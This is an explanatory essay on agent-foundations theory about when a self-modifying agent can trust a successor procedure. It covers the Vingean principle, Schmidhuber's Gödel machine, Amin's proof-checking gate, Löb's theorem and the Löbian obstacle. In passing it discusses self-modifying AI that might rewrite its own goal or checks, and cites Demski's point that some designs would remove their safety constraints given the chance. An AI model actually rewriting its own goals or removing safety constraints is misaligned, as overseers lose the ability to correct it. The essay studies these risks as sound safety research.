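# When an agent may trust a reasoning procedure of its own making

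## What it means to adopt a new reasoning procedure

A reasoning procedure is an algorithm that turns an agent's information into beliefs or decisions. Examples include long division, a weather model, a chess program's search and a doctor's rule for reading a scan. An agent that can write algorithms can write new procedures for itself, and it then has to decide whether to act on their outputs. The procedure it uses now is the incumbent, and the new one is the candidate. The decision is hardest when the candidate is faster or better than the incumbent, because the agent then cannot check every output.

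Most of the theory comes from research on self-improving machines, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but the problem is wider. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists several ways an agent can improve: it can make tools, build successor agents, or just learn. In their view, an agent that learns over time faces much the same problem as an agent that builds another, because its future self is one more part of the world that it has to reason about.

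### Why an agent would want one

The ideal reasoner of probability theory would gain nothing from a new reasoning procedure, because it already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use a box to show how far real reasoners are from this ideal. The box contains a Rube Goldberg machine (an absurdly complicated contraption). A ball goes in, rolls through the machine and drops out of one of two chutes. Under standard probability theory, a reasoner can be uncertain about which machine is in the box, but once it knows the machine, it must also know which chute the ball will come out of. A reasoner with limited computing power can have the full blueprint and still not know. Soares and Fallenstein call this logical uncertainty.

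For such a reasoner, a quick way of guessing the exit is useful even though it adds no fact about the machine. Similarly, the rules of chess already fix which moves are best in every position, but no computer can search the whole tree of possible games, so chess programs use shortcuts. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* points out that an agent cannot compute with small resources what it would compute with large ones, and that its environment keeps changing while it computes. The paper proposes that the agent learn a model of itself along with its model of the world, and use the self-model to judge possible improvements.

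A candidate procedure that the agent wrote itself is also like the box. The agent has the blueprint, because it wrote the procedure, but it may still have little idea what the procedure will output.

### The Vingean principle

Some results are easy to check. An agent with a new method for factoring numbers hardly needs to trust it, because multiplying the factors confirms the answer, however hard they were to find. A forecast or a chess move has no such quick check. To confirm it, the agent would have to redo the work with the incumbent procedure, which uses up the time the candidate was meant to save, and where the two disagree, the incumbent may well be the one in error. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) notes that people already cannot check all the mathematics that computers do, and expects that as AI systems grow more independent, people will be just as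 unable to monitor their decisions.

The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know what moves it would make. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, points out that if they had known, they could have played at least as well themselves by copying those moves. So as a chess program gets stronger, its makers can be more confident that it will win, but less confident about its next move.

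The programmers had more general knowledge. They understood how Deep Blue searched through possible continuations, and according to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, this justified an abstract belief that the search worked towards winning. They also had evidence from past games, including a match that an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996. Under the more general Vingean principle, an agent's trust in a successor has to rest on general reasoning about it, because the agent cannot predict the successor's particular actions. A successor is either the agent that exists after a self-modification or a new agent that the first one builds. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the principle in 2013 after the writer Vernor Vinge. Soares and Fallenstein argue for it on the grounds that if an agent could check what its successor would do in every situation, it would already know the successor's actions,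 and the successor would not be any smarter.

As a reader of the Arbital entry objected, a person with pen and paper could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program line by line. But the calculation would take hopelessly long, and the principle concerns reasoners who have a deadline. Without a deadline, the agent could predict the candidate, but it would also have much less reason to adopt it. The principle is also limited, as the entry states, to domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful child can often predict an expert's moves.

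In the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares write that expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, fails to reflect the principle. Demski and Garrabrant attribute this to the model's assumption that an agent knows all logical consequences. If such an agent knows that its future self will act rationally, it knows exactly what that self will do. In ordinary planning, by contrast, a driver plans the route to a new city and leaves the individual footsteps for later. Updateless decision theory requires far more of the earlier, less capable self, which must choose its reactions to all possible observations in advance.

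Even deciding to think for another minute counts as adopting a reasoning procedure, as Arbital notes. A chess player cannot know in advance what it will conclude in that minute, or it would not need the minute. It keeps thinking because it expects its further thoughts to aim at winning. This is self-trust, an agent's reliance on conclusions that it will reach later, or that a reasoner like itself reaches, without checking each one. In formal work, the agent's argument must also do without knowing the specific conclusion, so the agent may reason that *whatever* action its successor takes will have some property, without naming the action.

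### Consulting, delegating and replacing

An agent can rely on a candidate procedure in several ways, which differ in how much harm a mistake can do. It can consult the candidate, treating the output as evidence alongside whatever else it knows. It can delegate to the candidate, acting on the output while keeping the power to stop. Or it can replace its current procedure, overwriting it with the candidate. A mistake in consulting may spoil one answer, while a mistake in delegating keeps doing damage until the agent notices. After a bad replacement, the agent may no longer be able to notice the mistake. This is especially likely if the change reaches the agent's core, the part that decides which procedures to use and how far to rely on them, in which case the candidate also judges every later candidate.

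The formal literature mostly studies replacement. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), an agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and at each step the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy that will make the next choice. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) uses the same construction for agents with limited rationality. The agent therefore chooses at every step whether to keep its current policy, and a policy that always selects itself counts as "non-modifying". An agent that evaluates a rewrite as though its present policy would stay in charge miscalculates the rewrite's value, so the 2016 paper defines a "realistic" probability measure that accounts for the change. Both papers assume, as a worst case, that the agent has unlimited power to rewrite itself. Demski's *Understanding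 Trust* takes a related approach and distinguishes self-modifying actions as a subset of the actions open to the agent.

A small program makes replacement concrete. It runs in a loop: a function named chooseAction looks at the state of the world and picks an action, the program updates the state, and it computes a number, the utility, which measures how good the new state is. Someone proposes to swap chooseAction for a new function, chooseAction2. One possible condition for accepting the swap is that there is some step N after which the new version always does better:

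there exists N such that, for all n > N, utility2(n) > utility(n).

The condition is consistent with the Vingean principle, since it refers to no particular action. But it is weaker than it looks, because it sets no limit on N or on the losses before N. An agent could satisfy it and still be worse off for a thousand years.

No algorithm can decide such a condition correctly for every function that might replace chooseAction. But the agent writes chooseAction2 itself, so it can keep to versions it is able to analyse. It might sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and draw an arrow from group A to group B whenever some state in A could lead to some state in B. The diagram then contains every path the real program could take, and probably some it could not, so if every path in the diagram is safe, the program is safe too. Engineers use methods like this to verify quite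 complex software.

The problem is harder when chooseAction2 will write a chooseAction3, and so on, with each version smarter than the last. The present agent cannot diagram a function that nobody has designed yet, so it needs a general argument that each version will reason correctly about the next. Whether it can have such an argument depends on what it may assume about reasoning like its own.

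### What trust may mean

Trusting a candidate may mean believing that its outputs are correct. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, uses the word in this sense: among deterministic logical agents that share the same axioms, trusting a later agent means being able to prove that whatever it concludes will be true. Trust may also mean believing that the candidate's stated probabilities are calibrated, so that about nine in ten of the claims to which it assigns 90% are true. Or it may mean believing that the agent will get more of what it values by using the candidate, after accounting for computing time and any other drawbacks.

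A procedure can easily have one of these properties and lack another. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but not useful. A theorem prover that never errs but takes a week is useless for a question that expires in an hour. An overconfident candidate, whose "99%" claims hold only nine times in ten, can still be the best one available, provided the agent knows to read 99% as 90%. A faster sorting routine that returns the same lists as the old one is no more correct, and its only added value is the time it saves. Someone who demands correctness will reject candidates that someone who asks about usefulness would accept, and both will say they are asking whether the candidate can be trusted.

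### A running example

Suppose an agent answers a stream of yes-or-no questions. Each answer is worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The agent knows that its incumbent procedure is right 80% of the time. It has written a candidate procedure, which got 90 of 100 test questions right.

The agent could consult the candidate, weighing its answer against the incumbent's whenever they differ. It could delegate to the candidate, but track its accuracy and return to the incumbent if that drops. Or it could delete the incumbent. If the candidate is right 90% of the time and the incumbent 80%, and their mistakes are independent, the candidate is right in about 69% of their disagreements (0.18 out of 0.26). The best policy is then to give the candidate's answer every time, so consulting helps only if the agent can tell which questions the candidate tends to get wrong.

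Expected utility is the average value of a choice, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The incumbent's expected utility is 0.8 per question. If the candidate's test score were its true success rate, its expected utility would be 0.9 minus the utility lost by running it. The candidate would still be ahead, at 0.85, if that loss were 0.05 per question, but a loss of 0.12 would bring it down to 0.78.

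But the score of 90 is only evidence about the candidate's true rate, and the agent's conclusion should also depend on its prior, the probabilities it held before the test. In a simplified case where the true rate must be either 80% or 90%, a score of 90 out of 100 is about 39 times as likely at the higher rate. An agent that began with even odds should now be about 97.5% sure of the higher rate. Another agent, which has seen many promising candidates turn out ordinary and began with a probability of 1%, should now be about 28% sure. The candidate's expected score is just under 0.90 for the first agent and about 0.83 for the second. If 0.05 is subtracted for running the candidate, the first agent should adopt it and the second should keep the incumbent. Neither calculation accounts for the possibility that later questions will differ from the hundred in the test.

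Logic offers a different kind of support. A formal system consists of an exact language, a set of starting sentences (the axioms) and rules for deriving further sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A simple program can check a proof because checking requires no understanding of the subject. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency, since a system that never contradicts itself may still prove something false.

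An agent can prove facts about programs. Soares and Fallenstein note that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can express a sentence that is true exactly when the Rube Goldberg machine sends the ball to a given chute. But to prove that the candidate will beat the incumbent on future questions, the agent would need axioms that describe where the questions come from, and the proof would be no more reliable than that description. The agent would also have to assume that its formal system is sound, and Löb's theorem limits how much of its own soundness such a system can prove.

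The literature gives four main answers to how an agent should treat a candidate reasoning procedure. The agent can demand a proof, as does the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It can adopt the candidate only if it passes a statistical test that keeps the chance of a false verdict below a stated bound. It can let the candidate compete with other procedures, and give it more or less influence according to how well its predictions turn out. Or it can treat the candidate like any other source of information, and rely on it only as far as doing so raises expected utility after accounting for the resources it uses.

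## Requiring a proof before any change

The strictest of these answers is to require a proof before any change. The best-known design that does this is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* (2003), a paper whose fifth version appeared in 2006. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The argument for requiring a proof starts from the limits of testing. A chess program can play a thousand practice games before anything depends on it. But an agent that aims to collect as much reward as possible over its whole life can fully test a program only by running it until that life ends. Schmidhuber points out that such an agent could test only one program. A proof can establish how a test would turn out without running it, and a finished proof takes little time to check.

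The proof also comes before the change, while the agent can still decide not to make it. Schmidhuber's earlier self-modifying programs used a rule called the success-story algorithm, which periodically reviewed past self-modifications and undid any that had not brought a lasting rise in the rate of reward. Such a rule catches a mistake only after it has done harm, and only if the agent still works well enough to run the review.

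### How the machine works

A Gödel machine runs a single program, p, which starts with two parts that run in parallel. One is a problem solver that deals with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other is a proof searcher that looks for improvements to p. In MIRI's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink, who was then trying to build a working Gödel machine, adds a scheduler that divides computing time between the two. The searcher may rewrite any of this software, including itself.

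The searcher reasons from axioms that the designers put into p. The hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the contents of the machine's memory. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the instruction pointer, which marks the current place in a program, goes up by one at each step unless a jump is due. The reward axioms specify the resources that computing uses and the value of particular inputs. For instance, the total reward might rise by 3 whenever two given bits of memory both read 1. The environment axioms limit how the world may respond to what the machine does. They may be weak enough to allow any probabilities that a computer program could calculate, or strong enough to make every input predictable in advance. Other axioms supply arithmetic and probability theory, and state what the memory contained at the start, including p itself. A program can contain a full description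 of itself, and programmers use the same idea to write programs that print their own text.

The remaining axioms define the goal, in the form of a utility function. A typical one is

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at step t, and T is the machine's last step. E_μ is the expected value when the environment follows a probability distribution μ. μ may be unknown, but the environment axioms describe a set M that contains it. So u is the expected total reward from now until step T. Searching for proofs leaves less time for other work, and u accounts for that too.

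To find proofs, the searcher runs small programs called proof techniques. A technique can change a proof only through a fixed set of instructions, such as one that adds an axiom and one that applies a rule of inference to earlier lines, so a bad technique can waste time but cannot produce an invalid proof. The searcher gives each technique a share of time that depends on its prior probability, which falls with its length. If some technique would find a proof in f steps and has probability P, the searcher needs at most a fixed multiple of f/P steps. This bound can be very large. With ten possible instructions, a technique of twenty instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the bound is about 10²⁰ times f. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can shorten the search by rewriting the searcher, as soon as it has a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. In Marcus Hutter's earlier proof-based search,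 the searcher could never change.

An instruction called state2theorem brings observations into the proofs. It reads part of the memory, which also receives inputs from the environment, and adds the content to the proof as a theorem with a time stamp, for example that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555. Some parts of the memory change while being read, so the instruction first checks that a stable reading is possible.

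A proof technique can also write a program into a variable named switchprog. This program is the proposed change, and running it may rewrite almost everything in the machine. An instruction named check then looks at the last line of the current proof, to see whether it is a target theorem:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)].

At time t₁, slightly in the future, the machine runs switchprog if the variable switchbit is 1 and keeps running p if it is 0. The target theorem therefore states that switching yields more utility than leaving p unchanged. Only check can start switchprog. When it finds such a theorem and enough time remains before t₁, it sets switchbit to 1, waits for t₁ to pass, and transfers control to switchprog.

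### Why the comparison already counts later rewrites

The target theorem compares one proposed change with no change. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is meant to show that the machine will not therefore take the first small improvement it finds and miss a larger one. If the axioms are consistent, then for any utility function that the designers can formalise, switching because of a proved target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different switchprog later.

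The proof depends on what "no change" means. If the machine leaves p alone, p keeps searching and will adopt any better rewrite it can justify. The utility of leaving p alone therefore already includes the benefit of those later rewrites, minus the utility lost by waiting for them.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 questions left to answer and is right 80% of the time. It finds a rewrite that would raise this to 85% but would also delete the proof searcher. If it kept searching, then after another 100 questions it would adopt a rewrite that is right 95% of the time. Switching now is worth 850 right answers, while leaving p alone is worth 80 + 855 = 935. The target theorem for the first rewrite is therefore false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. If the better rewrite would arrive only after 900 questions, leaving p alone would be worth 720 + 95 = 815, so switching at once would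 be better. According to Schmidhuber's *The New AI*, a proof of the target theorem means that no alternative the search could still find is worth waiting for.

The left side of the inequality also includes the later effects of a rewrite. If a rewrite would lead the machine to make bad changes later, the expected losses from those changes lower the utility of switching now. A critic asked whether the machine might replace its utility function with a bogus one that promises enormous rewards. It can do so only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the present function. Schmidhuber (2007) extends the optimality claim to rewrites that destroy the proof searcher. In a world where the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, running the searcher wastes time, and a Gödel machine may delete it.

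"Global" here means only that the chosen rewrite is better than waiting for whatever this particular searcher would find from these axioms in the remaining time. Much better programs may exist that the searcher would never reach. Consistency is also too weak an assumption for the conclusion, because consistent axioms may still be wrong about the environment. The argument requires soundness, at least for target theorems.

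The comparison also makes proofs harder to find. To show that switching beats leaving p alone, the machine has to put an upper limit on what p would achieve if left alone, including through rewrites that nobody has thought of yet. By the Vingean principle, it cannot predict those rewrites one by one. Schmidhuber replies that the machine only has to prove which utility is higher, without calculating either. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one subroutine and leaves the rest alone, it may be easy to prove that the gain outweighs the time needed to install it. He expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. His example is an agent with an empty fridge at eight in the evening, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that it should set off now and leave the other decisions for later. The example uses a relaxed target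 theorem, with ≥ in place of >, which requires only a proof that the change will not make things worse.

### What 90 right answers would prove

Suppose the agent in the running example is a Gödel machine, and switchprog would overwrite its incumbent with the candidate that got 90 of 100 test questions right. The instruction state2theorem can supply the theorem that a counter of right answers reads 90, but that theorem alone implies nothing about whether the candidate will get the next question right.

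To get any further, the machine needs axioms that connect the test to later questions. They might state that the later questions come from the same source as the first hundred, and that the candidate has the same chance of being right on every question, regardless of its results on the others. The reward axioms have to specify how much a right answer adds to the reward and how much running the candidate subtracts, here 0.05 per question. The machine also needs the incumbent's success rate and the number of questions still to come.

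The proof also needs a prior. Suppose the environment axioms state only that the candidate's true rate is either 80% or 90%, without assigning probabilities to the two cases. A proof must then hold in both. If the rate is 80%, switching loses 0.05 per question on average, so no proof that switching is worthwhile can exist, even after the candidate scores 100 out of 100.

If the axioms include a prior, the machine can prove the results calculated earlier, that the candidate is worth more per question than the incumbent if the prior gives even odds, and less if it gives the higher rate a probability of 1%. Both proofs are valid, and they reach opposite conclusions only because the designers chose different priors.

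A machine that began with even odds may still have to wait, because the target theorem compares switching with everything p might do instead. Suppose p would otherwise run the candidate alongside the incumbent for another 100 questions, earning 0.75 on each, and so learn which rate is the true one. If 1,000 questions remain, switching now is worth about 848 and waiting about 839, so the machine should switch. If 10,000 remain, the values are about 8,475 and 8,478, so it should wait.

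Schmidhuber answers the general worry about uncertainty by noting that a proof can be about probabilities. Machine learning researchers routinely prove theorems about methods for random environments, and the machine can do the same once it has the axioms of probability. He is right that the machine does not need certainty about the world, but someone has to specify in advance what the world might be like and how likely each possibility is. Steunebrink later concluded that nobody can do this well enough. According to the project summary reproduced in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, proofs rest on idealised assumptions that describe the real world inaccurately and incompletely. If an agent meets a situation that its designers did not foresee, the proof may no longer apply. This criticism carries some weight because Steunebrink had worked on the machine himself. He proposed instead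 that a system should make small, reversible changes and keep those that experience supports.

### The limits that Schmidhuber concedes

Some useful changes cannot be proved useful. Any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber adds that for some environments and utility functions, the machine will never prove any target theorem.

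Schmidhuber also cites the speed-up theorem of the computer scientist Manuel Blum, which shows that some computable functions have no fastest program. For every program that computes such a function, another one computes it far faster on all but finitely many inputs, so no rewrite could produce the fastest possible program. Schmidhuber responds to this and similar results that a Gödel machine can still use the improvements it can prove. He adds that theorems about infinite classes of functions matter little to a machine that will deal with a limited number of events in its limited lifetime.

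The practical limit is more serious, because a real machine cannot benefit from a change if the proof would take more time or memory than it has. *Can Machines Design?* (2018), which adapts the Gödel machine to the work of designers, repeats a remark by the AI researcher Laurent Orseau that the machine would need an extreme amount of computation to run on reasonably complex problems. The paper does not implement its own version. In 2013 Steunebrink told MIRI that he had solved one technical part of the problem, letting a running program interrupt and inspect itself at almost any moment, about 50 million times per second on an ordinary desktop computer. He had not yet encoded the system's operating rules in a form the system could reason about, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible further obstacle. More recent systems use the Gödel name but do not require proofs. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting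 AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber co-authored, as a partial implementation, and calls formal proofs of long-term benefit nearly impossible in practice.

Schmidhuber's general defence is that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, humans cannot do much either. This is reasonable as a claim about finding proofs, but people seldom wait for a proof. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because patients who took it got better. A defender could reply that the doctors were estimating expected utility from experience, and that a Gödel machine with a suitable prior could prove that the same choice was right.

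The reply works less well when the uncertainty is about mathematics. The expected value in the utility function averages over ways the environment might behave, but not over what a known program will compute, because the hardware axioms already settle that. Suppose a candidate chess program beats the incumbent in 900 of 1,000 practice games from randomly chosen positions, and both programs are deterministic. Its success rate over all positions is then a mathematical fact, like the path of the ball through the Rube Goldberg machine. Most people would take the 900 wins as strong evidence about that rate, but the Gödel machine would need either a proof or axioms that treat the results of its own computations as uncertain. Schmidhuber comes close to allowing such uncertainty when he suggests, in discussing faulty hardware, that a realistic machine would give each theorem only a probability of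 being true.

### Changes that carry proofs

A proposal by the computer scientist Nada Amin keeps the proof requirement but drops the comparison of utilities. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) is about computational reflection, a program's ability to inspect and modify itself. Users of several experimental programming languages with this ability could prove very little about their programs, since any part of a program might change the meaning of the rest. Amin sees a similar fault in Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, whose rules of thumb generated new ones with no guarantee that they were sound.

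In Amin's design, a small, trusted program called the gate decides which changes to admit to a system called the substrate. A proposer suggests each change and supplies the evidence that the gate requires, which in the strictest version is a formal proof. Nobody has to trust the proposer, because the gate rejects bad proofs. A language model can therefore be the proposer even though it often makes mistakes.

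This division of labour goes back to theorem provers of the 1970s. Amin argues that it has become practical for self-modifying systems because proof checkers now work at scale and language models can write proofs as well as programs. Recent papers support both claims. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes AI systems that complete proofs about cryptographic code written for real use. The kernel of Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, checks each proof, so an error by the AI cannot make a false result pass as proved. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. These results weaken considerably the objection that AI systems prove nothing interesting without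 human help, which Schmidhuber in 2003 had to answer by citing computer-assisted proofs such as that of the four-colour theorem. But both results show that a program matches a mathematical specification, and neither requires a theory of how the world will respond to the program.

Amin's main example concerns interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. In her substrate, interpreters form a tower in which each level runs the one below. She explains in *lean-grey*, one of her code repositories, that a program can reach up a level and change the rules by which it runs. One such rule determines what happens when a program applies something to a list of arguments. In the original language, (2 3 4) makes no sense because 2 is a number, not a function. The proposed change makes a number act as multiplication by that number, so (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3.

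The gate requires a proof that the change is a conservative extension. In namin's *lean-emerald*, a simplified version of the system, this means that the new rule gives the same result as the old rule whenever the old rule gives one, and may do anything where the old rule fails. The gate admits multiplication by numbers because Lean's kernel has accepted such a proof. It refuses a second change, which would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would become 6 and so no proof can exist. With the gate switched off, the system installs both changes and (+ 1 2) becomes 6.

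Amin distinguishes the policy, which each change must satisfy, from the guarantee, which holds for the system after any number of changes. If every change satisfies the policy, the system remains a conservative extension of the original. *lean-emerald* contains a formal proof of this, and a proof that if a program without side effects gives a result on the original system, it gives the same result on the modified one. The proposer of one change does not have to reason about what later proposers will do, because their changes must satisfy the policy too. In a Gödel machine, by contrast, each proof has to account for the effects of all possible later rewrites.

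### A property is easier to prove than a gain

Conservative extension is a relation between two programs, so proving it requires no axioms about the environment and no prior. Nobody has to predict which questions will come up or what the agent would have discovered by waiting. For the same reason, the proof doesn't show that the change is useful. A rule that handles expressions nobody will ever write meets the requirement, and so would a rule that returned the old results much more slowly, because the property concerns results and not running time.

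The property also excludes useful changes. In the running example, a single disagreement between the two procedures means the candidate is not a conservative extension of the incumbent, even if the candidate is right. The gate would reject it however well it scored, and would reject the correction of a plain error for the same reason. It could accept a candidate that answered questions the incumbent left unanswered, but the proof would give no reason to believe the new answers.

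The designers can require proof of a different property. Amin's list of policies includes avoiding unsafe operations and meeting a written specification. An agent might require a proof that a candidate always returns yes or no within a second and never writes to the memory that holds the core, and then judge its accuracy by other means. This seems the most practical use of proof for an agent like the one in the example. It limits the harm a bad candidate can do, but leaves open whether its answers can be trusted.

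Another of Amin's programs, *climber*, applies the gate to the rules of reasoning themselves. A language model proposes new axioms for a small system of logic, together with a proof that they are true. Lean checks the proof and either admits the axioms or returns an error message, after which the model may try once more. The original system cannot prove Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, which is true in ordinary logic. Once the gate has admitted the law, the system can prove it, and a general theorem guarantees that no series of admitted extensions will lead to a contradiction. The program's documentation describes this as only a first step in a very simple logic. The axioms that a typical run admits are textbook laws, so the language model has not discovered any new principle of reasoning.

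An extension of this kind can also prove that the original system is consistent, which the original could not do. The certificate comes from Lean, a far stronger system that is outside the small logic and can prove its axioms true. A Gödel machine that rewrites its own proof searcher has no stronger system to rely on. The agents in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) also lack one. They approve a self-modification only if they can prove it safe, so they run into Löb's theorem.

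## Why a proof-based agent struggles to trust an equal

An agent that acts only on proofs may want to build a successor of the same kind, with the same axioms and goal. Even though so little would change, the agent cannot prove that the successor will always act safely, unless their axioms are inconsistent. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

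Let T be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and let □P stand for the sentence "T proves P". T can express this sentence because a proof is a finite string of symbols, and numbers can encode strings. The sentence □P → P then means that if T proves P, P is true. Anyone who relies on T believes this for every P. But T itself can prove it only for those sentences P that T can prove anyway. With ⊢ for "proves", Löb's theorem is:

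if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

Gödel had shown that a suitable system can neither prove nor refute a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Löb answered with his theorem, which implies that a sufficiently strong system always proves such a sentence (Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, 2025, *Löb’s Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*).

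The proof relies on three facts about provability:

1. If T proves A, then T proves □A.
2. T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
3. T proves that if □A, then □□A.

It also uses Gödel's method of self-reference, which supplies a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → P. In words, S states that if S is provable, then P is true. Now suppose that T proves □P → P. T can then reason as follows:

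1. Suppose □S. Since S implies □S → P, facts 1 and 2 give □(□S → P).
2. Fact 3 gives □□S, so by fact 2, □P.
3. Since □P → P, it follows that P.
4. Steps 1 to 3 establish □S → P. This is what S states, so T has proved S.
5. By fact 1, T also proves □S. Together with □S → P, this gives P.

P can be any sentence, even 0 = 1. A system is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1, so if T proved □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, it would prove its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, T would then also prove 0 = 1, and this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

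As Bailitis and colleagues point out, a single system has many formulas that express provability, and they differ in strength. But if T is consistent, no formula Pr that satisfies fact 1 lets T prove Pr(A) → A for every A. Suppose one did, and let L be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "not Pr(L)". If Pr(L), then L, and so not Pr(L). T can therefore prove "not Pr(L)", which is equivalent to L. By fact 1, T then also proves Pr(L), and contradicts itself.

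### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, derived a problem for self-modifying agents from this theorem. In a simple version, an agent performs an action a only if T proves Safe(a), meaning that a is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule. By the Vingean principle, it cannot list what the successor will do. It knows only that whatever the successor does, T will have proved it safe. To conclude that the successor's actions will *be* safe, it needs T to prove

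for every action a, □Safe(a) → Safe(a).

Suppose T proves that some action d, such as flooding the building, is unsafe. If T also proved the general sentence, it would prove □Safe(d) → Safe(d), and by Löb's theorem it would prove Safe(d). T would then prove d both safe and unsafe, and since an inconsistent system proves everything, the agent could justify any action. A consistent agent therefore cannot approve a successor on these grounds, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

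The difficulty concerns only proofs that the agent has not seen. If the successor showed the agent a proof of Safe(a), the agent could check it and would then have proved Safe(a) itself. For the same reason, requiring every new version to come with a proof does not help. In the earlier chain of programs, where chooseAction2 writes chooseAction3 and so on, the present agent may be able to prove that every later version will have such a proof, but it still cannot infer "this version is safe" from "T proves this version safe".

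In the literature's terms, the agent's way of deciding does not tile. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them in its successors. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) treats tiling as a test of agent designs, and considers a design faulty if an agent built to it would turn itself into something else given the chance. He argues that designers should care about this even if they never intend to let the agent modify itself, because they are in effect working against an agent that would remove its safety constraints at the first opportunity.

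### Successors with weaker axioms

The agent can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms under which whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. If T₀ is sound, so are all the others. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, because it follows directly from T₁'s axioms that whatever the successor proves is true.

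But each successor must use a theory one level lower. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ and rewrites itself daily reaches T₀ after 100 days, and can then no longer approve a successor that uses T₀. An agent that rewrites itself to improve also ends up with weaker mathematics, since T₁ proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent and T₀ cannot.

Adding more levels only delays the point where the chain of successors stops. A system that combines all the levels T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can prove the soundness of each one. But if the agent's first successor uses one of these levels, that level must be some particular T_n, and the chain stops n generations later.

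### The procrastination paradox

An endless series of systems U₁, U₂, U₃, …, each proving the next one sound, would never run out of levels, but Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox (2013) shows the danger of such a series. Suppose an agent has to ensure that somebody eventually presses a button, no matter when. Each day, the agent prefers to leave the button to the next day's agent, but it presses the button itself unless it can prove that somebody eventually will.

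On the first day the agent reasons in U₁: "Tomorrow's agent will press the button, or it will leave it alone after proving in U₂ that somebody will press it. Whatever U₂ proves is true. So somebody will press it." The agent therefore does not press the button. The next day's agent reasons the same way in U₂, trusting U₃, and so on, so nobody ever presses it. Each agent has proved a false sentence, so none of the systems is sound, even if all of them are consistent. The agents would never observe their mistake, because on any given day somebody might still press the button tomorrow.

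An agent that trusted its own system T completely would put off the task in the same way. Fallenstein and Soares found in their 2014 model that simple approaches either let the agent postpone an important task for ever or stop it from approving even obviously safe rewrites, and a good repair has to avoid both failures.

### A countdown with no fixed start

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism lets every generation use the same axioms. One version adds to arithmetic a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and axioms of the form

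if κ > 0 and □φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Here φ(κ) is any sentence that may mention κ, and □ means provable in the extended system. Each time a proof relies on the system's soundness, κ drops by one. But no axiom fixes κ's starting value, so the successor's system is exactly as strong as the agent's.

Suppose the agent acts only if it can prove "if I do this today, nothing will go wrong today or in the next κ days". The successor will follow the same rule tomorrow, and has some harmless default in case it finds no proof. The agent considers two cases:

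1. If κ = 0, the agent only has to prove that its action does no harm today. It does this directly, without relying on the successor.
2. If κ > 0, the successor will act only on a proof that nothing will go wrong tomorrow or in the κ days after that. By the new axiom, this is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. So nothing will go wrong from tomorrow until κ days from now. Adding today completes the proof.

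Someone outside the system can show by induction that its theorems hold for every value of κ. The new axioms are trivially true at κ = 0, and if all theorems hold at one value, the axioms hold at the next. The agent's actions are therefore safe for any number of days. The construction also avoids procrastination. An agent that must prove "somebody will press the button within κ days" has to cover the case κ = 0, where somebody must press it today, so trusting tomorrow's agent to press it is not enough.

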